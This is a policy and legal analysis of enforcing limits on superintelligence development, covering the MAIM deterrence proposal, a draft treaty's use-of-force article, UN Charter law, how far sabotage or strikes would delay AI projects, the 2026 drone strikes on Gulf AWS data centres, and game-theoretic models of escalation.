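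| Middle-power coalition | Export controls, targeted sanctions, embargo, economic isolation | Extremely dangerous research | Members claiming self-defence | Yes, in extreme cases |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | International pressure, then force | A state that presses ahead regardless | Signatory states | Yes, as a last resort |

### A sequel to sanctions or an answer to danger?

MIRI's researchers usually describe force as something that follows other measures. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement, states may carry out narrow cyber and military operations "if other methods are ineffective". In response to concerns about countries outside the agreement, MIRI lists sanctions first, then cyber interdiction, then seizing or disabling hardware.

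Article XII is looser than either description. It requires sanctions first only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and even then it sets no period for them to work. A government could announce sanctions, decide the next day that the matter had become urgent, use force, and claim to have followed the rules. The exception could easily become the norm, because the article's first paragraph describes threats from superintelligence as so large and fast that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions".

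The exception has a sound basis in the threshold model, where waiting is a mistake if it makes an attack much less likely to work. A treaty that always required waiting would protect whoever moved fastest. Successful sanctions have taken years on average, while Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days. But the government that wants to attack would also decide whether the opportunity was about to close.

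In the middle-power plan, force is closer to a separate response than to a next step after sanctions. The economic penalties and the right to self-defence both grow with the danger of the research, and the right to self-defence doesn't depend on an embargo having failed. The plan does predict that embargoes will fail late in the race, when a superpower that thinks superintelligence is within reach might accept huge temporary losses for a chance of total victory. So if a coalition formed too late, its economic measures could no longer matter.

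### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter binds every government in this debate. Article 2(4) bans "the threat or use of force" against other states. Article 51 allows a state to use force to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force. A state can also consent to foreign military action on its own territory.

The UN Security Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39 of the UN Charter. Article 41 then lists measures that do not involve force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications. Article 42 permits action by air, sea or land if the Council considers that those measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Charter therefore contains both views of force found in the AI proposals, since the Council may turn to force because sanctions have failed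 or because it judges beforehand that they would.

In August 1990 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Less than four months later it authorised force unless Iraq withdrew by mid-January, although many people wanted to give the embargo more time to work.

The UN Security Council can act before any harm has occurred. In 2004 it declared that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was itself a threat to international peace, and it could declare the same of superintelligence. It could then lawfully order a data centre to close, and authorise its destruction if the owner refused.

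States can't give one another the right to attack by treaty. Article 103 of the UN Charter overrides conflicting obligations under any other agreement, and international lawyers generally regard the ban on aggression as a rule that no treaty can override. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on an existing right to attack, which they base on the Charter's self-defence provision, Article 51. If self-defence doesn't cover a strike on an AI project, Article XII of their draft treaty can't make the strike lawful against a country that never joined.

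Members might be in a different position, because they would have agreed to Article XII in advance. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, but the members' Assembly must decide to do so. Article XII leaves the decision to a single government. For a state that has left, Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed those sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter. They are a good precedent for collective sanctions on a state that has left, but they give little support to a missile strike by one of its former partners.

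### Imminence and necessity

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before it may defend itself. Those who think it can act earlier usually start from the case of the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed on the American side of the Niagara River in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that self-defence required a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

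Some governments now interpret imminence more broadly. In 2017 Britain's attorney general endorsed a list of factors that includes how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. The Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber operations by international lawyers, takes a similar approach. Most of its experts would let a state act in the last feasible window of opportunity if the other side is clearly committed to an armed attack.

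High stakes and a closing opportunity therefore carry some weight in law, but neither can substitute for an attack as the legal basis for force. In Article XII, "imminently" refers to the start of prohibited AI work, not to an attack, so a state could meet the article's condition years before anyone planned to harm it.

Force must also be proportionate to the aim of stopping the attack, and necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop it in time. If a chip embargo would be enough, a strike is unlawful even against a real attacker.

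Grimal and Pollard (2023) would relax these limits. They defend some pre-emptive action against grave threats that are not yet imminent, a position they call "highly provocative". But they are writing about AI that could help a defending state weigh the consequences of a war before starting it. They also still require a threat of grave force, and a training run isn't such a threat without some evidence of what its owner intends.

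### Sabotage below the level of force

Most of the methods that supporters of MAIM prefer are cyberattacks, which the Charter's drafters never considered. The Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical use of force. Operations that injure people or wreck machinery usually qualify, while those that only delete or corrupt data usually don't, although France says it doesn't rule out treating an operation without physical effects as force.

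In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as an "armed attack", which gives the victim a right to respond with force. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force, so the US government and the Court could disagree about whether serious damage to a server hall justified a missile strike in response.

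| Act against an AI project | Likely status | What could make it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Lawful unless a trade treaty forbids it | Usually nothing more is needed |
| Corrupting a training run without damaging equipment | Probably unlawful interference, short of force | A countermeasure, or possibly a plea of necessity |
| Disabling the cooling so that servers burn out | Use of force, possibly an armed attack | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation |
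| Blockading ports to keep chips out | Use of force, which a 1974 UN definition lists as aggression | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation |
| Firing missiles at a data centre | Use of force and almost certainly an armed attack | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation |

The measures in the first and fourth rows have the same aim but very different legal status. A country that makes chips may refuse to sell them, but it may not put warships around a customer's ports to stop others from selling. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo didn't violate the general rule against intervention, although it did breach a friendship treaty between the two countries.

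A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but becomes lawful because it answers another state's earlier breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The response must not involve force, must aim to make the other state comply, and must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must normally ask for compliance first, though it can skip some of the notice in urgent cases.

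An AI treaty would greatly change the legal case for sabotage. If China joined a halt and then secretly trained a prohibited model, the United States could claim that a cyberattack to corrupt the training run was a lawful countermeasure. Other members could probably claim the same, because the International Law Commission treats a serious breach of a disarmament treaty as an injury to every party. If China had never joined, it would have violated no treaty obligation, and the same cyberattack would itself breach international law.

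*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI, partly because human rights law protects people from arbitrary loss of life. On its reasoning, no research or defence purpose could justify a project that ended in extinction. If courts and governments accepted such a duty, a state that let a reckless project continue might already be in breach, and other states could take countermeasures without a new treaty. Those countermeasures could not include military force, even if the breach were proven. Proof would be difficult because governments disagree about whether any given project risks extinction.

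A state can also plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In the leading case, Hungary stopped work on a system of Danube dams it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, because it feared environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but found that the dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain.

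Someone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky and Soares could try to argue that a runaway AI meets that test. Scher and colleagues argue from a weaker premise, that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Refusing to accept that risk may be good policy, but a 10% chance is far from certain and inevitable. The plea also doesn't help a government that wants to bomb a target, because the Commission excluded breaches of the most basic rules of international law, including the ban on aggression.

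### Is a bid for dominance an act of war?

Suppose China learns that an American company will soon start a training run that Beijing expects to produce superintelligence, and considers firing missiles at the data centre. American leaders may intend to use the system against China or to sell it as a commercial product, or they may not have decided. On the ordinary reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, China has no right to strike, because it has not suffered an armed attack. Even a broader reading that allows force before an attack would require evidence that the United States was committed to an armed attack and that this was the last chance to prevent it.

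Article 51 covers loss of control of AI least well, because it allows self-defence against an attack, and an accident has no attacker. Yet loss of control is the danger that most worries the people drafting these treaties.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for total power is the first act of aggression and that sabotage is a proportionate reply. They write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that critics who call the threat of sabotage coercive have mistaken "self-defense for aggression". Their best argument is that a state with superintelligence might become able to disarm its rivals before firing a shot, in which case a right of self-defence that began only with the first shot would be worthless.

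The UN Charter's tests are "use of force" and "armed attack", not "act of war", and building a weapon is neither. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that no rule limits a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Even when the United States and the Soviet Union had each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, neither had a legal right to bomb the other's factories.

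Treating the pursuit of AI dominance as an armed attack also has no obvious limit. The Trump administration openly seeks dominance in its AI plan. If that were an armed attack, China could lawfully bomb American data centres today, and the United States could claim the same right against any Chinese project with similar ambitions. Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve sabotage for narrower cases, especially a recursion, in which AI systems autonomously develop better AI, but that is hard to detect from outside.

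Those who would treat recursive AI self-improvement as an attack expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. The record on preventive force is discouraging for them. After the United States claimed a broader right of pre-emption in 2002, a UN panel of senior figures said in 2004 that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take its case to the Security Council. Governments would probably find it easier to ban recursive self-improvement by treaty than to agree that it counts as an attack.

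Until then, the ban on threats also poses a legal problem for MAIM. In 1996 the Court advised that declaring a readiness to use force is illegal if using that force would be illegal. A government that announced it would bomb any data centre that crossed a certain line could therefore break the law even if it never attacked. However, the Court declined to rule on nuclear deterrence itself, and states threaten one another often enough that this rule alone is unlikely to restrain them.

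A separate body of law governs the choice of targets once fighting has begun. Attackers may hit an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs a military's systems could qualify, but it would be much harder to justify attacking one that trains a commercial model that might only later have a military use.

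### The veto

A Security Council decision on force needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. China could therefore veto a resolution against a Chinese data centre, and the United States could veto one against an American data centre. Either could also veto a resolution against a friendly country that hosted its computers.

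Collective enforcement would therefore work mainly against countries with few advanced chips and no protector. MIRI's researchers address this by including the United States and China in the agreement from the start, so that the two could put pressure on other countries. The problem returns if either one cheats or leaves. The draft's surprise inspections need consensus in the Executive Council, and the inspection article doesn't require a member to recuse itself when the suspected site is its own. A state worried about such a site could appeal to the Security Council, as Article XII suggests, but the suspected country could veto action there.

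No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Since 1950 the Assembly has claimed the power to recommend collective measures when the Security Council is deadlocked. These can include armed force in cases of aggression or a breach of the peace. Running a data centre that had harmed no one would be neither, and the Assembly can't order any state to act.

A Security Council veto doesn't make it lawful for a state to attack on its own, but it can protect that state from Council action afterwards. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had used force unlawfully by mining Nicaragua's harbours and attacking its ports and oil installations. That October, the United States vetoed a Security Council draft resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment.

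## Would sabotage or strikes stop a rival's AI project?

A veto can protect an attacker from the Security Council, but the attack still has to delay the rival's project long enough to matter. In the threshold model, force beats sanctions only if it is more likely to stop the project in time. No state is known to have attacked a leading AI project, so any estimate of the delay has to rest on how developers build these projects, what happened to ordinary data centres that came under fire, and rough arithmetic.

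### Large sites that are hard to replace

The biggest AI projects depend on a few enormous sites that can't be hidden or moved. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia, an American national laboratory, estimated the size of eleven of them in the United States and China. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Project Rainier in Indiana, an Amazon site for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. It draws about 751 megawatts, roughly as much as 600,000 American homes.

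A developer that lost a data centre would also struggle to find a substitute. Many racks of AI processors now use so much power that they need liquid cooling, and older data centres can't run them without being rebuilt. New processors come from the same few suppliers that make chip denial possible, so the developer would have to wait its turn or persuade its government to take chips from other customers.

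### What an attack would leave behind

An attack on buildings leaves much of an AI project intact. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and a developer that keeps a copy in another city still has the model after losing the computers that produced it. Developers also save progress during training, so an interrupted run can resume from the last saved copy once they find enough processors. The researchers still know what they learned. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread it across several places, or put it somewhere hardened or underground.

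Suppose a project's computing power would quadruple every year if nobody interfered. At that rate, a country with one eleventh of its rival's computing power is about 21 months behind. Destroying half of the project's computing power sets it back six months. How much of that delay remains later depends on whether the project can still get chips. If new ones arrive on the original schedule, a year later it has 3.5 times the computing power it had before the attack instead of 4 times, which puts it only five weeks behind.

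| Share of computing power destroyed | Setback just after the attack | Setback a year later, if new chips arrive as planned |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| Half | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 8 weeks |
| Ten elevenths | 21 months | 10 weeks |

The setback shrinks because most of a fast-growing project's computing power is always new, so an attack does lasting damage mainly to a project that can't replace what it lost. That describes a Chinese project under American chip controls better than an American one, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage mainly from the side that is behind. Delaney's forecast counts only delays of six months or more to American AI, and on these numbers such a delay looks hard to cause. China would have to disable about half of the computing power behind the leading American projects and keep them from restoring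 it.

The damage from a strike depends heavily on how concentrated a project's computing power is. Losing a site that holds four fifths of it sets the project back about 14 months, while losing one of five equal sites sets it back about two. Training one model across distant sites is harder, but a government that expected an attack might readily accept that difficulty.

Better methods also shorten the delay. If they cut the computing power needed for a given model by two thirds every year, a project left with a quarter of its processors could train the model it had planned after about 15 months, without buying more chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect sabotage to slow AI but not stop it permanently, because they think better algorithms, hardware and distributed training will eventually let developers go beyond today's best models without big data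 centres. Similarly, neither the Stuxnet computer worm nor the bombing of reactors erased what nuclear scientists knew.

The arithmetic could also underestimate how far an attack would set back the target. It treats processors as the only bottleneck, but a new site also needs buildings and a power supply. It leaves out repeated attacks and the chance that engineers would refuse to work at a site that had just been bombed. On the other hand, a government might respond to an attack by taking over the project and giving it far more money.

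The length of delay an attacker needs depends on what it fears. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. If Beijing feared American dominance, delaying the American project by six months could be very valuable because China could catch up. If it feared losing control of AI, the same delay would only postpone the danger, unless the two governments used the time to agree on a halt.

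A state that is behind can also catch up by stealing its rival's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can keep out a determined great power, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A commenter defending the MAIM paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article calls theft arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Theft destroys nothing and is easier to deny than an explosion, so it is probably the better choice for a state that fears only its rival's dominance. If the state fears loss of control, theft makes things worse because the dangerous model then exists in two places.

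### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

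These attacks were acts of war in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes, not enforcement of any limit on AI. The buildings ran ordinary cloud services for banks, apps and other businesses, so the attacks are mainly useful as evidence of how long damage to a data centre lasts.

The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another if one fails. Two of the three zones in the UAE went down at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at the same time. AWS soon warned customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes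 Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

Recovery took even longer than that suggested. Further strikes hit Bahrain, and when a second zone there failed in April, the whole region went offline. AWS estimated that repairs would take several months. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that nearly eight months after the first attack, Amazon had still not restored service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE.

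Many of Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its buildings did. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS began advising customers to leave its Bahrain region after the first strike, and most had left before the region failed in April. The app company Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech report that relies on other outlets. Customers without copies elsewhere lost their data permanently.

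An AI developer could protect its weights as easily as Careem protected its records, but moving its training would be harder. Careem needed some ordinary servers, which Amazon has in abundance around the world, while a leading AI company might need hundreds of thousands of the newest processors in one place. The attacks in the Gulf suggest that a struck site may be out of use for most of a year or longer, at least while a war continues, but that the model would survive if its owner had kept a copy.

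The attacks also had little effect on plans to build more data centres. EnterpriseAM reports that construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite sharply higher insurance costs. In April, Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion site being built with American companies, but no strike followed. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE is now likely to spread the larger campus that includes Stargate across several locations, and officials are considering underground buildings and air defences. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going as planned.

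This weakens the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that large data centres can't easily go underground. The UAE hasn't chosen a plan, and the facilities it may put inside mountains would hold its most sensitive data, such as the military's. But UAE officials began looking for ways to reduce their exposure soon after the first missile and drone attacks. If the American and Chinese governments expected attacks on their own data centres, they would presumably do the same, and a later attack would then cause less delay than an earlier one.

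Since then, Iran has also begun to describe its threats as enforcement. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish countries that support AI companies he accuses of aiding attacks on Iran. "Assist them and face our enforcement," he wrote. He objects to help for Iran's enemies in a war and isn't demanding limits on how capable AI models can be.

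### Finding out in time

An attack that could delay a rival's project by a year helps only if the attacker knows when to launch it. Jason Ross Arnold describes this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold thinks that rivals can count chips and data centres fairly well, but that these don't reliably show how close a project is to superintelligence. Better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model trained with less equipment and much less money than its American competitors used.

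He adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and that spies will have to watch many laboratories with scattered sites. Spying also causes trouble because an agent checking on a rival's work looks much like one stealing it. A government may also spread false information to make its project seem less advanced than it is.

Arnold argues that a state could therefore make either of two terrible mistakes. It could miss a breakthrough that makes a rival dominant, or it could sabotage a harmless project. He imagines China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and Washington wrongly concluding that China is racing for superintelligence.

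The second mistake may be more common than it sounds. Suppose that one in twenty suspicious projects really is an intelligence recursion, and that a spy agency spots 90% of the real ones but raises a false alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, it would flag 45 of the 50 real ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be right. If it ran a second, equally accurate and independent check, about four in five of the projects flagged both times would be real. But the second check takes time, and it isn't independent if the rival has planted the same false story in the sources for both checks.

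An attacker may not have enough time. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could take only days to weeks, in which case a rival might learn about it only after it was over. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the more usual forecast of months to years "plenty of time to disrupt", but even six months could be tight. If a rival needs two months to notice, one to confirm and one to decide and prepare, it has two months left to act. If any of these steps takes twice as long, which is common enough in government, the rival may have a month or less.

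Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, inspections and other monitoring could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. That would give states more time, but earlier red lines would catch more ordinary projects, because the work leading up to a recursion looks more like normal business than the recursion itself. They would also bring back the problem of false alarms that Arnold raises, unless the monitoring is very good.

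Good monitoring may be hard to arrange. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors could double as spies. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects a similar problem with AI, since records that reassure a rival about a training run may also expose secrets. He also points out that a government has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a large lead to last, and that is the government rivals would most want to monitor.

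Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility would raise the risk of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of their proposals, which include measures to improve visibility. But their reply doesn't make sabotage any more likely to work, because a government that can't see a rival's progress will still time its sabotage badly.

### Where to draw the line

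Wildeford and Delaney, like Mazarr, think that AI development has no event that would call for a response as clearly as a nuclear launch does. A rival could advance through many small steps, none of which would give others a clear reason to attack. They also point to a bias towards the status quo. Governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable, and those attitudes would have to change a great deal for MAIM to work.

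Hendrycks and Khoja accept ambiguous red lines for everything except the recursion itself. They note that laws often use words like "reasonable" without defining them, and people still obey. They concede that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone. But they expect regular talks to clarify what each side will tolerate, and they think that if talks fail, the first mild acts of sabotage would show that a project had crossed a line.

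The legal comparison is weaker than it looks because courts decide case by case what "reasonable" means, and people learn from their decisions what to expect. Nobody would do this for data centres, and a government that found out what was unacceptable by being sabotaged would be learning it from an opponent rather than a court.

Ambiguity is also more useful for deterring a rival than for deciding when to attack one. If Beijing is unsure where Washington's limit is, it may stop well short of it, but the president still has to decide when to strike. The more gradual AI progress is, the easier it is for officials to keep waiting for better evidence until it is too late, as Wildeford and Delaney fear.

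They also question how well an attack would work. Nuclear retaliation is almost certain to get through, whereas nobody has tested a campaign against an AI project. A state that isn't confident of success has less reason to attack, and its threats are less credible.

### When only missiles would work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect leading AI projects, perhaps with government backing, to have much tighter security than companies have today. Such projects might use large numbers of AIs to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and better surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly hard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that even in wars, states with strong hacking forces have carried out few cyberattacks that severely damaged a chosen target.

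If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call "a dangerously unstable situation". A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed the rival was training its most advanced model there, perhaps after the rival had begun hiding its work. This scenario rests on a guess that AI will help defenders more than attackers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that nobody knows which side it will favour. They still consider deterrence worth studying because it might buy time, but they can't say whether it would be more dangerous than a race.

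In the threshold model's example, sanctions had a 0.2 chance of working at a cost of 1, and a strike had a 0.5 chance at a cost of 31. If covert sabotage is also available, with a 0.4 chance of working at a cost of 8, it is the best choice for a state that values stopping the project at anything between 35 and 230. If tighter security then makes sabotage useless, states in that range go back to sanctions if they value stopping the project at less than 100 and turn to strikes if they value it at more.

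On these invented numbers, hardening a project against hackers calms the states that care least but makes those that care most more dangerous. This gives some support to Hendrycks's advice not to prioritize security against superpowers, though leaving a project open to sabotage also leaves its weights open to theft. Hardening against missiles as well would lower the chance that a strike works and could push even worried states back to sanctions. But construction would be slow and visible, and a rival might attack before it was finished.

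### The delay from force and the delay from chip denial

Chip denial and force can be compared directly, since both leave a project with less computing power than it wanted. The elevenfold gap that Anthropic cites would delay China about as long as destroying ten elevenths of its computing power, and Washington could maintain that gap without using force. An attack that destroyed half of China's computing power would initially delay it less than a third as long.

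Changing the growth rate doesn't affect that ratio. If computing power only doubled each year, the elevenfold gap would amount to about 41 months, and destroying half of a rival's computing power would set the rival back 12. If it grew tenfold, the gap would be about 12 months and the setback about 4. The comparison depends far more on how much of a rival's computing power an attack could reach and how quickly the rival could replace it. Both are so uncertain for a well-protected Chinese project that the delay could be anywhere from a few weeks to a year or more. The effect of chip denial is uncertain too, because leaks and better methods shrink the gap by an unknown amount.

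The clear advantage of force is that it can remove chips the rival already has. An export ban introduced six months before a rival finishes its decisive model would hardly matter, but destroying half of the rival's chips could delay the model by months. Force therefore looks best very late in a race, when a government would also have the least time to check whether its fears were justified.

Economic pressure can do more earlier in the race. Iran's drones damaged three data centres, but the Gulf states kept building. Washington could do more to restrain them by letting a licence exemption expire. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can buy advanced American chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), and almost all of the UAE's access to such chips depends on one supplier, Nvidia. China would be much harder to restrain this way,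 since it has spent years learning to do without those chips. An attack on its data centres would still do most harm if the chip controls were working, because China could not easily buy replacements.

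## Would an attack on an AI project lead to a wider war?

Washington could keep chips from China for years without any fighting, but a strike on a Chinese data centre could lead to further fighting. The threshold model included all possible retaliation in a single number, the expected cost of force. Governments have little basis for estimating that number, because no great power is known to have attacked another's AI project. The available evidence consists of arguments about how such a conflict would spread, some game theory, and simulated crises in which people play the leaders.

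### How a limited attack could spread

An attacker might act too early. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think that under MAIM each side would study the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to prevent the attack. A government that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to rush, and its rival may attack sooner if it sees this.

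The victim might also hit back at something other than AI. If the United States had eleven times China's computing power, attacks that destroyed equal numbers of chips on each side would hurt China far more. Chinese leaders who wanted to inflict a comparable loss would have to attack other targets, perhaps satellites, ports or military bases.

The conflict could spread to Taiwan. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, Beijing claims the island, and Washington sells it arms. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate to war. A Chinese blockade would cut off many of the chips that American AI companies depend on, so Beijing could use one to retaliate and slow the American project at the same time.

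An attack meant only for an AI project might also disrupt other work done at the same site. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud-computing contracts worth up to $9 billion. The most sensitive military work runs in separate facilities, but an American commander who lost some computing services during a crisis couldn't be sure that the attacker's target was an AI project. Nuclear strategists call this kind of mixing "entanglement". They worry that in a conventional war, an attack on radars or satellites that also serve nuclear forces could look like preparation for nuclear war.

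The risk of a wider war also depends on the size of the attack. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker may not need to hit that many, since a few enormous sites hold much of the computing power. But a strike on one or two sites, though easier to contain, would probably delay a well-supplied project by only weeks in the long run, and a campaign large enough to do lasting damage would be hard to tell from the start of a general war.

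How far the fighting goes depends on a series of decisions. Suppose a government would have to choose to escalate four times for a cyberattack to become a general war. If the chance of escalation is 30% each time, the chance of general war is under 1%. At 50% it is about 6%, and at 80% it is 41%. Higher stakes would presumably make leaders more likely to escalate at every step, so the risk of general war could grow much faster than the chance of escalation at any one step.

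Nuclear powers have sometimes stopped fighting each other before it led to nuclear war. In May 2025 India bombed what it called militant camps in Pakistan, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Within four days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, and then they agreed to a ceasefire. This is some evidence that missile strikes on a nuclear-armed country don't make nuclear war inevitable. But neither government thought it was about to lose its place in the world for good, as a government falling behind in AI might.

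### The race or the threat?

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the AI race itself and expect an agreed escalation ladder to reduce them. Their plan only has to be better than an unmanaged race, so peace is too high a standard for judging it.

Even so, an agreed ladder could raise the risk of war, because a leader who believes that an attack will stay small is more likely to order one. Suppose that in an unmanaged race there is a 20% chance that one state attacks the other's project and a 50% chance that the attack grows into a war, for an overall risk of 10%. If a ladder cuts the chance of escalation to 20%, the overall risk falls to 4%, as long as attacks don't become more common. But if the chance of an attack rose above 50%, the overall risk would be higher than the original 10%. Strategists call this problem, familiar from the Cold War, the stability-instability paradox.

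The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threats of all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because carrying them out risked Armageddon. Washington moved to "flexible response", which gave it smaller nuclear options, and later negotiated limits on arsenals with Moscow. Drawing on those negotiations, Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wants a new détente based on AI arms control. The smaller nuclear options are harder to learn from because the superpowers never used them, so no one knows whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited.

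An escalation ladder for AI would also require both governments to interpret each step in the same way. The planned US–China channel for reporting serious AI incidents could help, but the two governments have not agreed on what either would regard as a limited response.

### Root's game of mutual sabotage

Root's paper for RAND models this rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, each country chooses once, either to cooperate or to sabotage. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and its equilibrium is mutual sabotage, where neither country can gain by changing only its own choice.

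The payoffs below are invented for illustration and are not Root's, but they have the order that a prisoner's dilemma requires. In this version, a state that sabotages its rival also continues its own project. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

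If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and −1 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Suppose a state that sabotages an unsuspecting rival gets a 20% chance of such a weapon, with a payoff of 20 for its owner and −20 for the rival. The payoff for sabotaging a state that holds back then rises from 5 to 9, and the victim's falls from −1 to −5. The advantage of sabotage over restraint rises from 2 to 6, whatever the rival does.

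Repetition often helps players out of a prisoner's dilemma, because they can punish betrayal later. If each state promises to hold back until the other sabotages and then to sabotage forever, cooperation can last in the first game as long as both value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. With wonder weapons, they have to value it at least three quarters as much. Yet Root finds that repetition makes the contest less stable. This can happen, for example, if a breakthrough ends the game. Two patient states that value next year at 90% of this year, but see a 20% chance each year that a breakthrough will make later punishment impossible, give next year a weight of only 0.72, just below the 0.75 needed to keep them cooperating when wonder weapons are at stake.

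When pre-emptive strikes are possible, each side also has to fear that the other will strike first. Imagine a state that would get 3 from peace, −1 from striking first and −9 from being struck. It prefers peace, but it does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of being struck is above one in three. Its rival may reason the same way, so each side's fear can increase the other's. Root finds that the option to pre-empt, like wonder weapons and repetition, strengthens the incentive to compete.

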